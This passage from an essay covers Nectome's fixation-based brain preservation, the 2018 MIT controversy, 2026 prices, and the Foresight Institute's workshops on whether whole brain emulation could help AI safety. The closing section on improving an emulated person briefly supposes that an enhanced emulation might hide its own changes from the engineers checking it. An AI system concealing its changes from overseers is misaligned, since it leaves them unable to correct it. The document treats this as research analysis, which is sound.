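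Research on unfixed brains has also continued. Thin slices can regain some biological function after vitrification, and the abstract reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* reports that researchers preserved the fine structure of a whole brain without fixing it first. If that method also keeps the wiring traceable in large brains, people may be able to delay choosing between uploading and biological revival. Fixation would still stop decay faster and protect the brain better if a freezer failed.

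## Nectome and the 2018 dispute over preserving brains for uploading

On 13 March 2018, the day the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded its large-mammal prize, MIT Technology Review published an article about Nectome, the winner's next project. Aurelia Song and Michael McCanna, both MIT graduates, had founded the company, and its website carried the question "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" The article, *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, said that Song would present Nectome the following week at Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and trains startups.

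Nectome took a refundable $10,000 deposit for a place on its waiting list, according to a press account quoted in LittleSis' *Nectome*, although Fortune (2018) reported the sum as the price of embalming a brain. By March 2018, 25 people had paid the deposit, including Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president. According to the same press account, Nectome planned to test the procedure on terminally ill volunteers in California, where doctors can legally help such patients to die, and clinical trials were years away.

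Nectome planned to begin preservation while the volunteer was still alive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the steps in a critical essay that month. The patient would be anaesthetised and connected to a heart-lung machine, then given embalming chemicals, which would cause death. Song's prize-winning method had worked this way in animals.

### MIT's withdrawal

MIT was involved through a small-business grant to Nectome from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Live Science's *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company* put the grant's total at more than $915,000. Quartz wrote that Nectome received $300,000 in 2017, but press accounts conflict over who received it, so MIT's share is uncertain.

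Edward Boyden's group at the MIT Media Lab was trying, under a subcontract, to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy, a technique the group had invented, to get better images of mouse brain circuits. The Media Lab said Boyden had no personal, financial or contractual tie to the company.

On 2 April the Media Lab announced that MIT would end the subcontract, citing the scientific premises behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements. The lab didn't criticise the mouse research, which it said could help with drug discovery and brain banking if it succeeded.

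Nectome's founders told Live Science the next day that they had no plans to attempt the procedure on people any time soon. In a website statement quoted in the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*, the company said that human brain preservation could greatly benefit humanity, "but only if it is developed in the light". The company also said that rushing the method into use would be extremely irresponsible.

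### The objections and the replies

The Media Lab objected on scientific grounds that nobody knew whether any method preserved enough of the brain, because neuroscientists hadn't established which molecules hold memories. The lab added that nobody can measure or create consciousness, so nobody could tell what, if anything, a simulated brain would feel. Brooks complained that the company had no idea how anyone would bring the brains back.

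Research on memory could settle the question about molecules, but Nectome could do nothing to answer the question about consciousness, which applies to every proposal for uploading people no matter how well the brain is preserved.

The Brain Preservation Foundation largely accepted that the matter was open. When it announced the pig prize, its president, Kenneth Hayworth, called for neuroscientists and doctors to begin debating whether the method preserves the brain's information. In *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, the foundation says it will promote services for the public only once at least a minority of neuroscientists agree that preserved brains contain useful information such as memories, which in its opinion hadn't happened yet.

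Song has since given a more confident answer. In *Less Dead* (2026), the essay that launched Nectome's current service, she argues that current theories of neuroscience imply that the procedure preserves everything needed to restore a person. Many of the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey on memory would not make so strong a claim.

Other critics objected to selling hope to the dying. Live Science's *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'* noted that most of the early coverage quoted no outside neuroscientists. Every expert Live Science contacted thought the plan was ridiculous. Nectome could reply that its deposits were refundable and that it wasn't yet selling a service. Refunds limit the financial harm, but a slogan about backing up your mind promises much more than a place on a waiting list. Refunds also couldn't make up for the remaining life a patient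 would lose by going through with the procedure.

The critics were right about the law. Assisted-death laws in the United States let a terminally ill person swallow prescribed drugs, but they don't let a company attach a living patient to a pump and replace the patient's blood with fixative. Nectome now explains this in Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (2026), which says that preservation can start only after someone declares the patient legally dead. Song considered campaigning to change the law but decided to make the method work after death instead.

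Some people also worried that the publicity would damage neuroscience. Upworthy Science's *The Dangers of Hype* used Nectome as an example of how exaggerated claims can mislead patients and reduce trust in science. MIT's name had made the company look more credible, which gave the university its own reason to leave.

Nectome responded by trying to win over researchers. According to STAT, it recruited Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, to assemble an ethics board. The board's questions included how customers could give informed consent and what would happen if a government demanded access to someone's preserved memories. In November 2018 Jessica Radley, a new employee, held informal meetings about memory research during the Society for Neuroscience's annual conference. The Brain Preservation Foundation answered that preserving whole brains is useful for brain banks and connectomics,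 whatever people think of uploading.

Song was involved in a similar argument about exaggeration in 2026. She had helped found Eon and was still advising it when viral posts described the company's fruit fly simulation as an upload. In the discussion under *Less Dead*, she called the simulation a "partial upload" and blamed the confusion on hype and on Twitter. Another commenter replied that even "partial upload" was misleading. The model had the fly's wiring but not the measured strengths of its synapses, and its walking came from a separate program that could run without the simulated brain.

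### Making it work after death

Song originally hoped a team would have about two hours after death to begin, which would have let Nectome work with hospices and wait for patients to die naturally. Tests on donated human bodies ruled this out. In the best case, a 46-year-old man with ALS had died with medical assistance, and Song began pumping in the chemicals about 90 minutes later. The chemicals didn't reach some regions of his brain. Hayworth looked at images from a region they did reach and didn't think anyone could trace its wiring.

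Experiments on rats then gave the 12-minute limit, and Nectome spent several years making the surgery fast enough to meet it. The team's best time on a pig is four and a half minutes. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reproduces the abstract of the resulting 2026 preprint, which reports traceable pig brains and is the source of the 14-minute limit for pigs.

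The 14-minute figure comes from very few animals. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that the procedure succeeded in one pig after 13.8 minutes and failed in two others after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. If there is a sharp limit in pigs, these results put it between about 14 and 18 minutes. They can't show how much the limit varies between animals.

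Kalfus and colleagues, who work for brain preservation organisations including Nectome, reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid gets through the brain's vessels after blood flow stops. They found that it clearly gets through less well the longer flow has stopped, but they found no consistent cut-off. In one set of rabbits, fluid reached the whole brain after interruptions of less than five minutes, but after 15 minutes about half the brain received none. In another rabbit experiment, 15 minutes without blood flow left 51 percent of the brain unfilled in untreated animals, but 8 percent in animals given the drug mannitol beforehand.

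Such treatments might eventually give preservation teams more time. The review also describes human brains that still let some fluid through hours or days after death. This partial flow is useful to a brain bank that needs a few good samples, but a person who hopes to be emulated needs the fixative to reach every region.

Nectome's most independent test so far used a single rat. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which also supports AI safety work, visited the laboratory to decide whether to recommend funding. Song gave the rat a blood thinner and simulated an assisted death. After the rat's heart stopped, Song waited five minutes as a stand-in for the surgery. The rest of the procedure took about nine hours. Song cut the brain in half and kept one half at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Critch used a random number generator to pick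 four slices from each half and took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley.

After consulting several neuroscientists, Critch concluded that the wiring was traceable and that the two halves were almost equally well preserved. Random selection makes this better evidence than images the company chose itself. But the evidence comes from one small, healthy animal, and the delay was less than half the proposed limit.

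The oven test simulated long-term storage. ASC originally cooled brains to −135 °C, but Nectome now intends to keep people at −32 °C, a temperature that an ordinary industrial freezer can maintain and at which the antifreeze still prevents ice. Song estimates that storage at about −122 °C would cost roughly ten times as much. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's projection that key molecules would degrade by only 0.1 percent in about 6,000 years at −35 °C, but nobody has tested this over long periods. By the rule of thumb that Song and Dever use for cooling, 12 hours in the oven equals only about ten months at −32 °C, so simulating a century would take about two months.

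### Services and prices in 2026

Nectome began selling preservations in spring 2026. The initial list price was $250,000, with a limited number available in advance for $100,000. For $20,000, people could instead buy a card whose discount grows over ten years. Someone using the card after five years would pay $112,500 if the list price hadn't changed. Buyers can transfer either purchase to someone else, so a healthy customer might buy one for a parent.

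Clients must be terminally ill and able to travel to Oregon, which allows non-residents to use its assisted-death law. Nectome plans to have them stay with their families for a few days before the procedure. Afterwards the body should be stable at room temperature for months, long enough for an open-casket funeral at home, before it goes into permanent cold storage. Nectome preserves the whole body and doesn't respond to emergencies. Its chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, said clients would formally donate their brain and body for research (New Scientist article, reposted in Prisco, 2026, *Huge leap for brain preservation*).

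When *Less Dead* appeared, Nectome hadn't preserved any human clients, and the nonprofit that would look after them didn't exist yet. Song planned to model the nonprofit on the fund that the cryonics organisation Alcor uses, and to set aside enough money at each preservation for 100 years of storage. She expected thousands of preservations a year within a few years, which seems very optimistic for a service with no completed cases. In May, Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) described the company as still preparing to offer the procedure.

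In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation wanted the full human procedure tested in animals or donated bodies, with published results, before anybody offered it to patients. Nectome has now done much of the animal work. But its published human results come from bodies it reached too late, so nobody has shown that the procedure works on a person within the time limit. The limit is also based on a quick death, and a patient whose circulation fails slowly after taking the drugs could suffer damage before the time limit begins. An old or sick patient's blood vessels may also be harder to clear than a young pig's.

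The closest alternative is Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit in Oregon that also uses chemical fixation. Its *Services* page lists a price of $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body, with 20 percent off for long-term members. The price includes sending a team anywhere in the continental United States, so Sparks can help people who die unexpectedly. But a team flying in will almost never arrive within 12 minutes, so Sparks' clients run a greater risk that part of the brain will decay before fixative reaches it. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute still rely mainly on cold and antifreeze without fixation. Song advises people who already have emergency arrangements with such organisations to keep them, because Nectome can't help with a sudden death.

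### The effect on funding

There is no public evidence that the 2018 affair reduced funding for brain preservation or emulation. Nectome lost a respected research partner when MIT ended its subcontract, but that decision didn't cancel the federal grant. Nectome had three employees by early 2019, including the newly hired Radley, and was still operating seven years later, although the subtitle of Upworthy Science's article says the episode "unraveled" the company.

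Some investors and neuroscientists may have stayed away because of the headlines. Decisions like that rarely leave a record, and the field was so small that a few lost donations would be hard to detect. At least one funder wasn't put off. After his visit, Critch recommended a $550,000 investment through SFF, and Nectome received it.

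## Foresight Institute's emulation workshops since 2023

People in the early debate over emulation and AI safety assumed they had decades to prepare. By 2023, many people who worried about AI expected AGI much sooner, and some of them asked whether a concerted effort could develop emulation in time. Foresight Institute began holding workshops on this question. The Californian nonprofit was founded in the 1980s to support technologies that established funders consider too early or too interdisciplinary.

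The first workshop took place outside Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023. Anders Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, who runs Foresight, chaired it. About thirty people attended, including several long-standing advocates, such as Randal Koene, Kenneth Hayworth and Aurelia Song, and people from OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety.

### Three conditions

Foresight Institute presented speeding up emulation as differential technological development. If emulations existed when AGI arrived, some of the world's software minds would already have human values. The workshop report set three conditions for this strategy to be workable. AGI must not be extremely near, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and rushing must not create other dangers or ethical problems.

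Meeting the first two conditions separately isn't enough, because emulation has to arrive before AGI. Suppose emulation would take 40 years at the current pace and AGI is ten years away. Even a program that halved the time to emulation would finish ten years too late. Short AGI timelines therefore made the strategy seem urgent but also less likely to work. Sandberg titled his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

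Participants in an informal survey disagreed about when AGI would arrive, though they tended to take short timelines seriously. Lisa Thiergart, an AI alignment researcher, said she had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. Opinions about emulation varied even more. Song thought somebody might upload a human brain within five years, because transformers, the networks behind language models, might learn the structure of the brain as they had learned that of language. But one working group allowed 50 years for a complete model of the brain that included its non-neuronal cells.

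On the third condition, participants worried that the neuroscience would also help people build non-human intelligence. They also discussed failed uploads and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. Participants did not settle whether the strategy met the conditions, and the report called their discussion exploratory and speculative.

### Eight proposals and $6,000 in prizes

After the talks, working groups proposed projects and the participants voted on them. The table lists the proposals in order of votes, with each group's own estimates.

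| Proposal | Aim | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging survey | Compare ways to scan neurons, synapses and membrane proteins | $5,000 to $50,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| Simplest emulation | Emulate a very simple nervous system, then harder ones | $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs | About a year for a first demonstration |
| Brain-computer interfaces for alignment | Try many ways of using the devices to make AI safer | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first experiments |
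| Neural pretty-printer | Turn artificial networks into realistic simulated tissue, to test reconstruction methods | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Minimum viable upload search | Find the simplest organism or slice of tissue worth uploading | About $50,000 | 6 months |
| Low-fidelity mouse upload | Model one mouse from recordings of its whole life | About $10 million | Not given |
| Missing-data tests | Delete parts of artificial networks and try to restore what they did | Not given | 1 to 6 months or more |
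| Model including non-neuronal cells | Add glia and signals that bypass synapses | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a full model |

The top three projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, enough to plan a project but not to carry one out. The imaging group was to spend its prize on a follow-up workshop. The second group was to pay someone to write a full experimental plan, and its prize was less than half a percent of the lowest budget for the project itself. The third group was to map which brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain activity directly, might reduce the risk from AI.

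The simplest-emulation group wanted to verify that an upload had captured a memory before moving on to larger systems. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested much the same test in 2008. The group planning the search for a minimum viable upload considered worms and two other microscopic animals, rotifers and tardigrades. Starting this small is sensible because nobody has yet convincingly emulated a worm, and a failure would be much easier to investigate in a few hundred neurons than in 70 million.

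The mouse project took almost the opposite approach. Foresight Institute describes a plan to record a mouse's entire life on video and audio, then use machine learning to infer an artificial network that would behave as the mouse did. The researchers would assume that a suitable network design existed and learn its details from the data. They would use a scan of the mouse's connectome to help check whether the network was functionally equivalent to the animal. They would also give a two-year-old mouse new tasks and compare its reactions with the network's predictions.

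This could avoid a lot of unsolved neuroscience. But a model fitted mainly to behaviour is closer to a simulation than an emulation, like the language model trained on somebody's diary. It could predict the mouse's usual habits through a completely different internal process, then fail in situations the recordings didn't cover.

### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, presented the most concrete plan for a human upload in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines @ WBE Workshop 2023* (2023). He proposed combining expansion microscopy with antibodies that mark the receptors at synapses. He discussed the plan further with Sandberg, Thiergart and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online conversation whose title uses his internet handle. He said the plan was the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads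 before 2040, given unlimited funding.

Dalrymple argued from the speed of thought that a scan has to capture membranes and synapses but can leave out DNA and most of the machinery inside the cell. People react quickly, so each neuron must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can cross the gap at a synapse but can't diffuse much further, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes.

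A map of the membranes' shape wouldn't be enough, though. Proteins embedded in a membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, start and stop the neuron's spikes, and release its neurotransmitters. Dalrymple guessed that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter. The scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed across every neuron, and this is why he wanted antibody labels. The plan has five main steps:

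1. Grow organoids, which are small clusters of living human neurons, and record their activity under a microscope. Living slices of human brain provide a second test.
2. Slice and expand the same tissue, label its proteins with fluorescent antibodies, and scan it.
3. Train a machine-learning system to predict the recorded activity from the scan. It learns which equations and parameters go with which arrangement of proteins.
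4. Cut up a preserved human brain automatically and distribute the slices among many microscopes working in parallel.
5. Use the trained system to fill in the parameters that nobody measured while the person was alive, then run the model.

Koene thought the 2008 roadmap lacked a way to get from scans to function, and the third step addresses that gap. The step also avoids having to record every neuron in a living person.

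Dalrymple estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker. A fluorescence microscope can distinguish only a limited number of colours, which restricts how many kinds of protein can be labelled at once. Technicians might wash out one set of labels and apply another, but repeated washing could degrade the sample. They might also join several dyes into one multicoloured tag, though he wasn't sure the chemistry would work on something as small as a receptor.

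Researchers might be able to label far less tissue if the size of a synapse and the shape of its neuron reveal which proteins are present. They could then scan most of the brain with X-rays from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. This would be much faster, but X-rays can distinguish very few labels. Synapse size predicts synapse strength in one region of mouse cortex, which is mildly encouraging. Dalrymple pointed out that checking the idea would still require labelled samples from every area of the brain, so researchers would have to solve the labelling problem first either way.

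A human brain expanded 11-fold in each direction would have a volume of about 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed Dalrymple assumed for a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane at a time, imaging that volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes and cost more than $100 billion. If AGI is less than a decade away, finishing before it arrives would take many more microscopes or much faster ones, and the research that has to come before imaging would also need to fit in that time.

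Other participants in the conversation doubted that the experiments would show what was missing. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the recordings well and still be wrong. Thiergart thought the behaviour of a small piece of tissue might depend on signals that only a whole brain supplies. Organoids also have no behaviour that researchers could use to test a model, whereas they could test whether a worm's upload remembered where to look for food.

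The argument from reaction times drew objections too. Much of the thinking people value takes minutes, days or longer, which is long enough for slow chemical changes to affect it. One commenter noted that a worm can reset its response to temperature through changes inside a neuron that take several hours. At the Oxford workshop, Barry Bentley had cited imaging of whole worms in which synapses directly connected only about 1 percent of neuron pairs with correlated activity. That figure alone doesn't prove that signals bypass synapses, because two neurons can be correlated through a third. But Bentley also reported that most of the worm's neurotransmitter receptors aren't opposite the cells that release the matching chemical, which is harder to explain with a wiring diagram.

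Dalrymple said in the comments that even successful uploads, if made by any process he knew of, would probably be unable to form new memories. He thought they might still be useful if researchers could divide hard problems into pieces small enough to solve without learning. A critic answered that an emulated physicist who couldn't build on new knowledge wouldn't write groundbreaking papers, and that existing AI could do many of the remaining tasks.

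This is a serious problem for the safety case, which relies on emulated researchers making original progress before anyone builds AGI. A researcher who couldn't remember yesterday's work would be poorly suited to this, however fast they could think. Dalrymple also said he didn't think uploading would save the world even if the learning problem were solved, which was partly why he wasn't pursuing it. He went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

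### Berkeley, May 2024

The second workshop had twice as many participants and a broader subject. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that 60 people met in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May to compare four routes to safer AI:

- High-fidelity emulation would reconstruct a human brain in biological detail.
- Low-fidelity emulation would train models on partial data, such as recordings of behaviour and neural activity.
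- Brain-computer interfaces would help people work with AI or keep up with it. The group that took up this route also considered raising human intelligence through gene editing.
- "Prosocial" AI would borrow from the neuroscience of empathy to make artificial agents more considerate.

The last two wouldn't copy a brain. Catalin Mitelut planned to record rodents' brain activity and behaviour, then predict both with methods like those behind language models. Patrick Mineault estimated that a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models train on, and thought there might be nearly enough recordings to train this kind of model on brain data. The low-fidelity route had more support than in 2023, when there was only one such proposal and it came sixth.

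Participants estimated that high-fidelity human emulation would take about ten years and low-fidelity human emulation about seven, with either costing in the low billions of dollars. Rao describes these figures as ballpark estimates without unanimous support. The seven-year figure is also inconsistent with the low-fidelity working group's estimate of up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model. Because the estimates are so rough, the three-year difference is a weak reason to choose one route over the other.

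The low-fidelity route also weakens the original reason for trusting emulations, that they would work as human brains do. In the conversation about Dalrymple's plan, Thiergart had warned that a network trained to predict neural activity might produce the right outputs by some other process and then behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The workshop's comparison listed the same weakness, and the high-fidelity group considered its own approach safer.

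Maria Avramidou, then at Oxford, argued that emulations could start with human values and drift away from them if their surroundings rewarded different behaviour. Shulman had made a more extreme version of this point in 2010, predicting that competition would favour emulations willing to be deleted.

### The 2025 and 2026 meetings

The third workshop took place in San Francisco on 11 and 12 October 2025, according to Foresight Institute's *Workshops*. It again brought together about 60 people, including staff from brain-interface companies such as Neuralink and Synchron. The speakers included Edward Boyden of MIT and Viren Jain of Google Research.

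In 2023 Foresight described emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains." Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* later gave a different purpose, suggesting that neurotechnology could help people collaborate or compete with AI, or offer insights into building more human-like AGI. The last possibility is uncomfortably close to the neuromorphic AI that Bostrom had warned about.

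Less is public about what the 2025 participants concluded. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing ideas to the people who expressed them, and Foresight released recordings of only some of the talks.

In 2026, emulation became part of a general Foresight meeting about using AI in science, held in the San Francisco Bay Area from 28 to 30 September. Foresight's calendar for that year lists no separate neurotechnology workshop. *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* places emulation in one of three tracks, with brain-computer interfaces and exchanges between neuroscience and AI. The second track covered longevity and molecular technology, and the third covered better tools for research.

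Foresight Institute's 2023 meeting was devoted to whether emulation could arrive before AGI. At the 2026 meeting, emulation was one of many things AI might speed up. The change may partly reflect how useful AI has become across the sciences. Foresight's call for proposals, *AI-first science*, still has a heading for whole brain emulation.

### What became of the projects

The imaging survey has the clearest result. Foresight Institute lists Logan Collins and Todd Huffman among the group's contributors, and a year later they and Koene published a comparison with a very similar aim, *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). They thank Sandberg for helpful discussions but don't mention a Foresight grant, so it's unclear whether the $3,000 contributed.

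Collins and colleagues calculated that the fastest electron microscope in their comparison, working alone, would need about 140 years to image a mouse brain. A light-sheet microscope imaging expanded tissue might need less than five. The second figure is hypothetical because it assumes the tissue is expanded more than it was in that microscope's own demonstration, and nobody had a reliable way to cut such large expanded samples without losing material. The team thought expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years, but called this highly uncertain. Dalrymple had hoped for human uploads before 2040. Their paper concentrates on tracing the wiring, so it doesn't resolve his worry about labelling membrane proteins.

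The groups that won second and third prize seem to have published no results. The pretty-printer did not win a prize, but Carboncopies is pursuing a similar idea in its Brain Emulation Challenge.

The mouse proposal influenced Foresight's later plans more than its sixth place suggests. In 2024 Foresight said it would launch a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse emulation, and *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* listed the prize among its activities. However, Foresight's *Neurotechnology* page didn't mention it in October 2026. Foresight's larger grants also reflect the preference for cheaper methods. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* favors practical approaches such as low-fidelity emulation over "costly long-term research", which describes most of what high-fidelity emulation still needs.

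### The second roadmap

The 2023 participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed updating. Foresight planned to publish a "roadmap 2.0" at the 2024 workshop, but it was unfinished by then. A two-person team led the project, and a working group that included Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart expected it to take a few more months. The group planned chapters on how to judge an emulation and on the main approaches and timelines, with appendices on topics including AI safety.

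No document appears to have come out under that name, although one talk at the October 2025 workshop was already called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap". The closest document is the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which has partly the same origins. Niccolò Zanichelli attended the first two workshops, and the report's website, State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, lists Sandberg as a contributor. The report names Foresight as one of its three funders. Work on it began in November 2024, the preprint appeared in October 2025 and the final version came out in January 2026.

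The new report provides much of the technical review the participants had asked for. But Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left out ethical and social questions, and they didn't test the three conditions from 2023. The report also has no equivalent of the planned appendix on AI safety, the subject that had brought the participants to Oxford.

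## What emulations or brain maps could do for AI safety

Since 2021, advocates have proposed four main ways emulations could make AI safer. Emulated researchers could work on AI safety. Emulated workers could do jobs that would otherwise go to AGI. Engineers could improve one emulated person step by step into a superintelligence. Scientists could study an emulation as an example of human values. A narrower proposal needs only a map of the brain circuits that produce basic drives, not a running emulation.

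Damon Binder examined four uses of running emulations in a memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026). His main objection to all four is that emulations will probably arrive after AGI. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s if things go well, but allows for another 20 to 50 years. Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

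AGI could then speed up emulation research, but some steps would still be slow. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Researchers would also want to scan and emulate a mouse, and correct their mistakes, before destroying a human brain. Binder thinks all this would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. The most dangerous period might be over by then.

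### Copying trusted researchers

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents running emulated safety researchers at high speed as an alternative to slowing AI down or making researchers more productive. A project would scan a few trusted people, make copies, and set them to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on the values people intend. Copies could also supervise AI systems, checking far more decisions than a human staff could. The plan resembles an OpenAI proposal to build an automated alignment researcher, except that this researcher would be a copy of a human.

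Salamon had hoped for emulations that think a thousand times faster than people. Binder calculates that current connections between chips limit them to about five times human speed. The model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to take a microsecond, which is about how long a single message takes to cross the network. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Each emulation would also need tens of thousands of AI chips, so there would be few of them.

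An emulated researcher might also have a different character from the original. Binder thinks an upload could turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane." Antidepressants change how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium impair their ability to form memories, and a change to one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how a person thinks. Yet people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. Binder infers that the rules for how neurons change over hours and days are much more sensitive to small errors than the rules for how they fire. An emulation that got the rules for change slightly wrong might seem normal at first and then drift, like someone who has been on a drug for months.

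Sandberg says in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* that people know the signs of a human mind going wrong. Researchers could also check whether an emulation's responses have the same internal causes as a biological brain's. This would help them catch gross errors, but it would be less useful against slow changes in judgement, which might appear only after the emulation had run for months. A change in character needn't be dangerous, however, since many people take antidepressants and remain trustworthy.

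Even a perfect copy of a person might not be trustworthy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, points out that people wage war and favour their own groups. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, raises further questions, and a copy with different experiences could turn out differently, as identical twins do. Binder adds that developers can see inside language models and put great effort into designing and testing them, which nobody can do with a person.

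But people can see inside a model without understanding it, as a defender of emulation noted while making a different point in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay opposing such research. Researchers can already read every activation in today's AI systems, but they have learned little from this about the algorithms inside. An emulation would be equally open to inspection, and people have much longer experience of judging human character. Still, nobody has ever had to judge a person who can be copied and paused, so this familiarity is only a moderate advantage.

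Another participant in that discussion suggested a less demanding version. Models trained on brain recordings might imitate a person for seconds at a time, and many of these imitations could work together, each handling a small piece of a larger problem. Dalrymple had a similar hope for uploads that can't form memories. The essay's author asked whether any arrangement of 30-second imitations could do enough, and what they would add to a modern AI that can run for longer. Without a good answer, they look like an expensive substitute for existing AI systems.

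### Doing the work that would go to AGI

If companies could hire emulated copies of skilled people, they would have less reason to pay for AGI, which might then arrive later and leave more time to make it safe. Society might also be better prepared, because people would already have learned to police large computers to stop emulated criminals from copying themselves and to protect emulated people from theft. AI systems would also have less of an advantage over a population that included digital people.

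This works only if emulations are good enough at the work to reduce demand for AI. Binder thinks they probably never will be, because the brain is a poor design to run on a computer. Evolution had to build it from slow chemistry, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A purpose-built AI can leave out both the chemistry and the unrelated activity.

Engineers might shrink an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it, a process called distillation. Binder thinks the smaller network could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. Capturing how a person's beliefs change over years might require running the full emulation for years of subjective time, which would be slow and might be cruel.

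Creating people to fill jobs also raises an ethical problem. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. These aims conflict in the case of emulated workers. Strict control makes the workers safer to employ, but if they are conscious, it means confining and deleting people.

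The proposal makes more sense if governments have already halted AGI development. A defender in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* recommended funding emulation after such a ban, and Binder also considers this the most favourable case. The ban would hold AGI back, giving researchers time to develop emulations, and emulations would make the ban easier to keep by supplying some of the benefits people had given up. But critics doubt that a ban could safely allow emulation research, since partial results might help people build AI.

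### Improving an emulated person

The most ambitious plan is to turn an emulated person into a superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation could modify itself to become more intelligent and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone. Engineers could help by making a small change to a copy, testing whether it was more capable and still had the same values, and restoring an earlier version if something went wrong.

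The plan is appealing because it starts from a mind that already cares about what people care about, and nobody knows how to build such a mind from scratch. One participant in the discussion thought that even an emulated chimpanzee, if it somehow became superintelligent, would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model.

Bostrom warned in 2014 that human behavior is a poor guide to how a modified emulation would behave. Binder makes a similar point by comparison with drugs, which can alter someone's personality through small chemical changes. Making that person much smarter would be a far larger intervention, and its effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an artificial system that engineers designed. Restoring an earlier version of the emulation helps only if somebody notices the problem, and a smarter copy might be better at hiding it.

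Even an emulation that kept ordinary human values as it was enhanced could become a tyrant. Another participant in the discussion noted that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and an enhanced emulation would be far more powerful than everyone else.

Starting with a human mind is an advantage, but each modification reduces that advantage, and the plan requires many. This use, too, depends on a long and well-enforced halt, because everyone else would have to stop improving AI while the work went on.

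### A specimen of human values

Researchers or an AI could learn from an emulation without having it do any work. They could give it the same dilemma many times, resetting its memory each time, and see which internal states led to its answers. They could also let it reflect for a long time and see which opinions it settled on. Even a very slow emulation might be useful for some of this.

Binder replies that language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people, whereas emulating them would mean killing them. One emulated person might also be unrepresentative, so a fair sample would require more people to give up their brains. Long reflection is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

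Advocates could answer that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A language model can describe kindness accurately and still act unkindly. That's true, but an emulation studied as a specimen would mostly supply more knowledge, and developers would still need a way to make an AI care. An emulation might help by revealing how a brain produces caring, but Binder points out that neuroscientists could learn about the brain's reward circuits long before anyone completed an emulation.

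### Mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that better connectomes would make AI safer even without a running emulation. His argument relies on a division of the brain into two subsystems, which Mineault and colleagues summarise. By his rough estimate, 96 percent of the brain, including the cortex, belongs to a "learning subsystem" that learns from scratch during life. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that the genome largely fixes. It sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. On this view, all human motivation begins with these innate circuits, and learning builds adult goals and moral beliefs on top of them.

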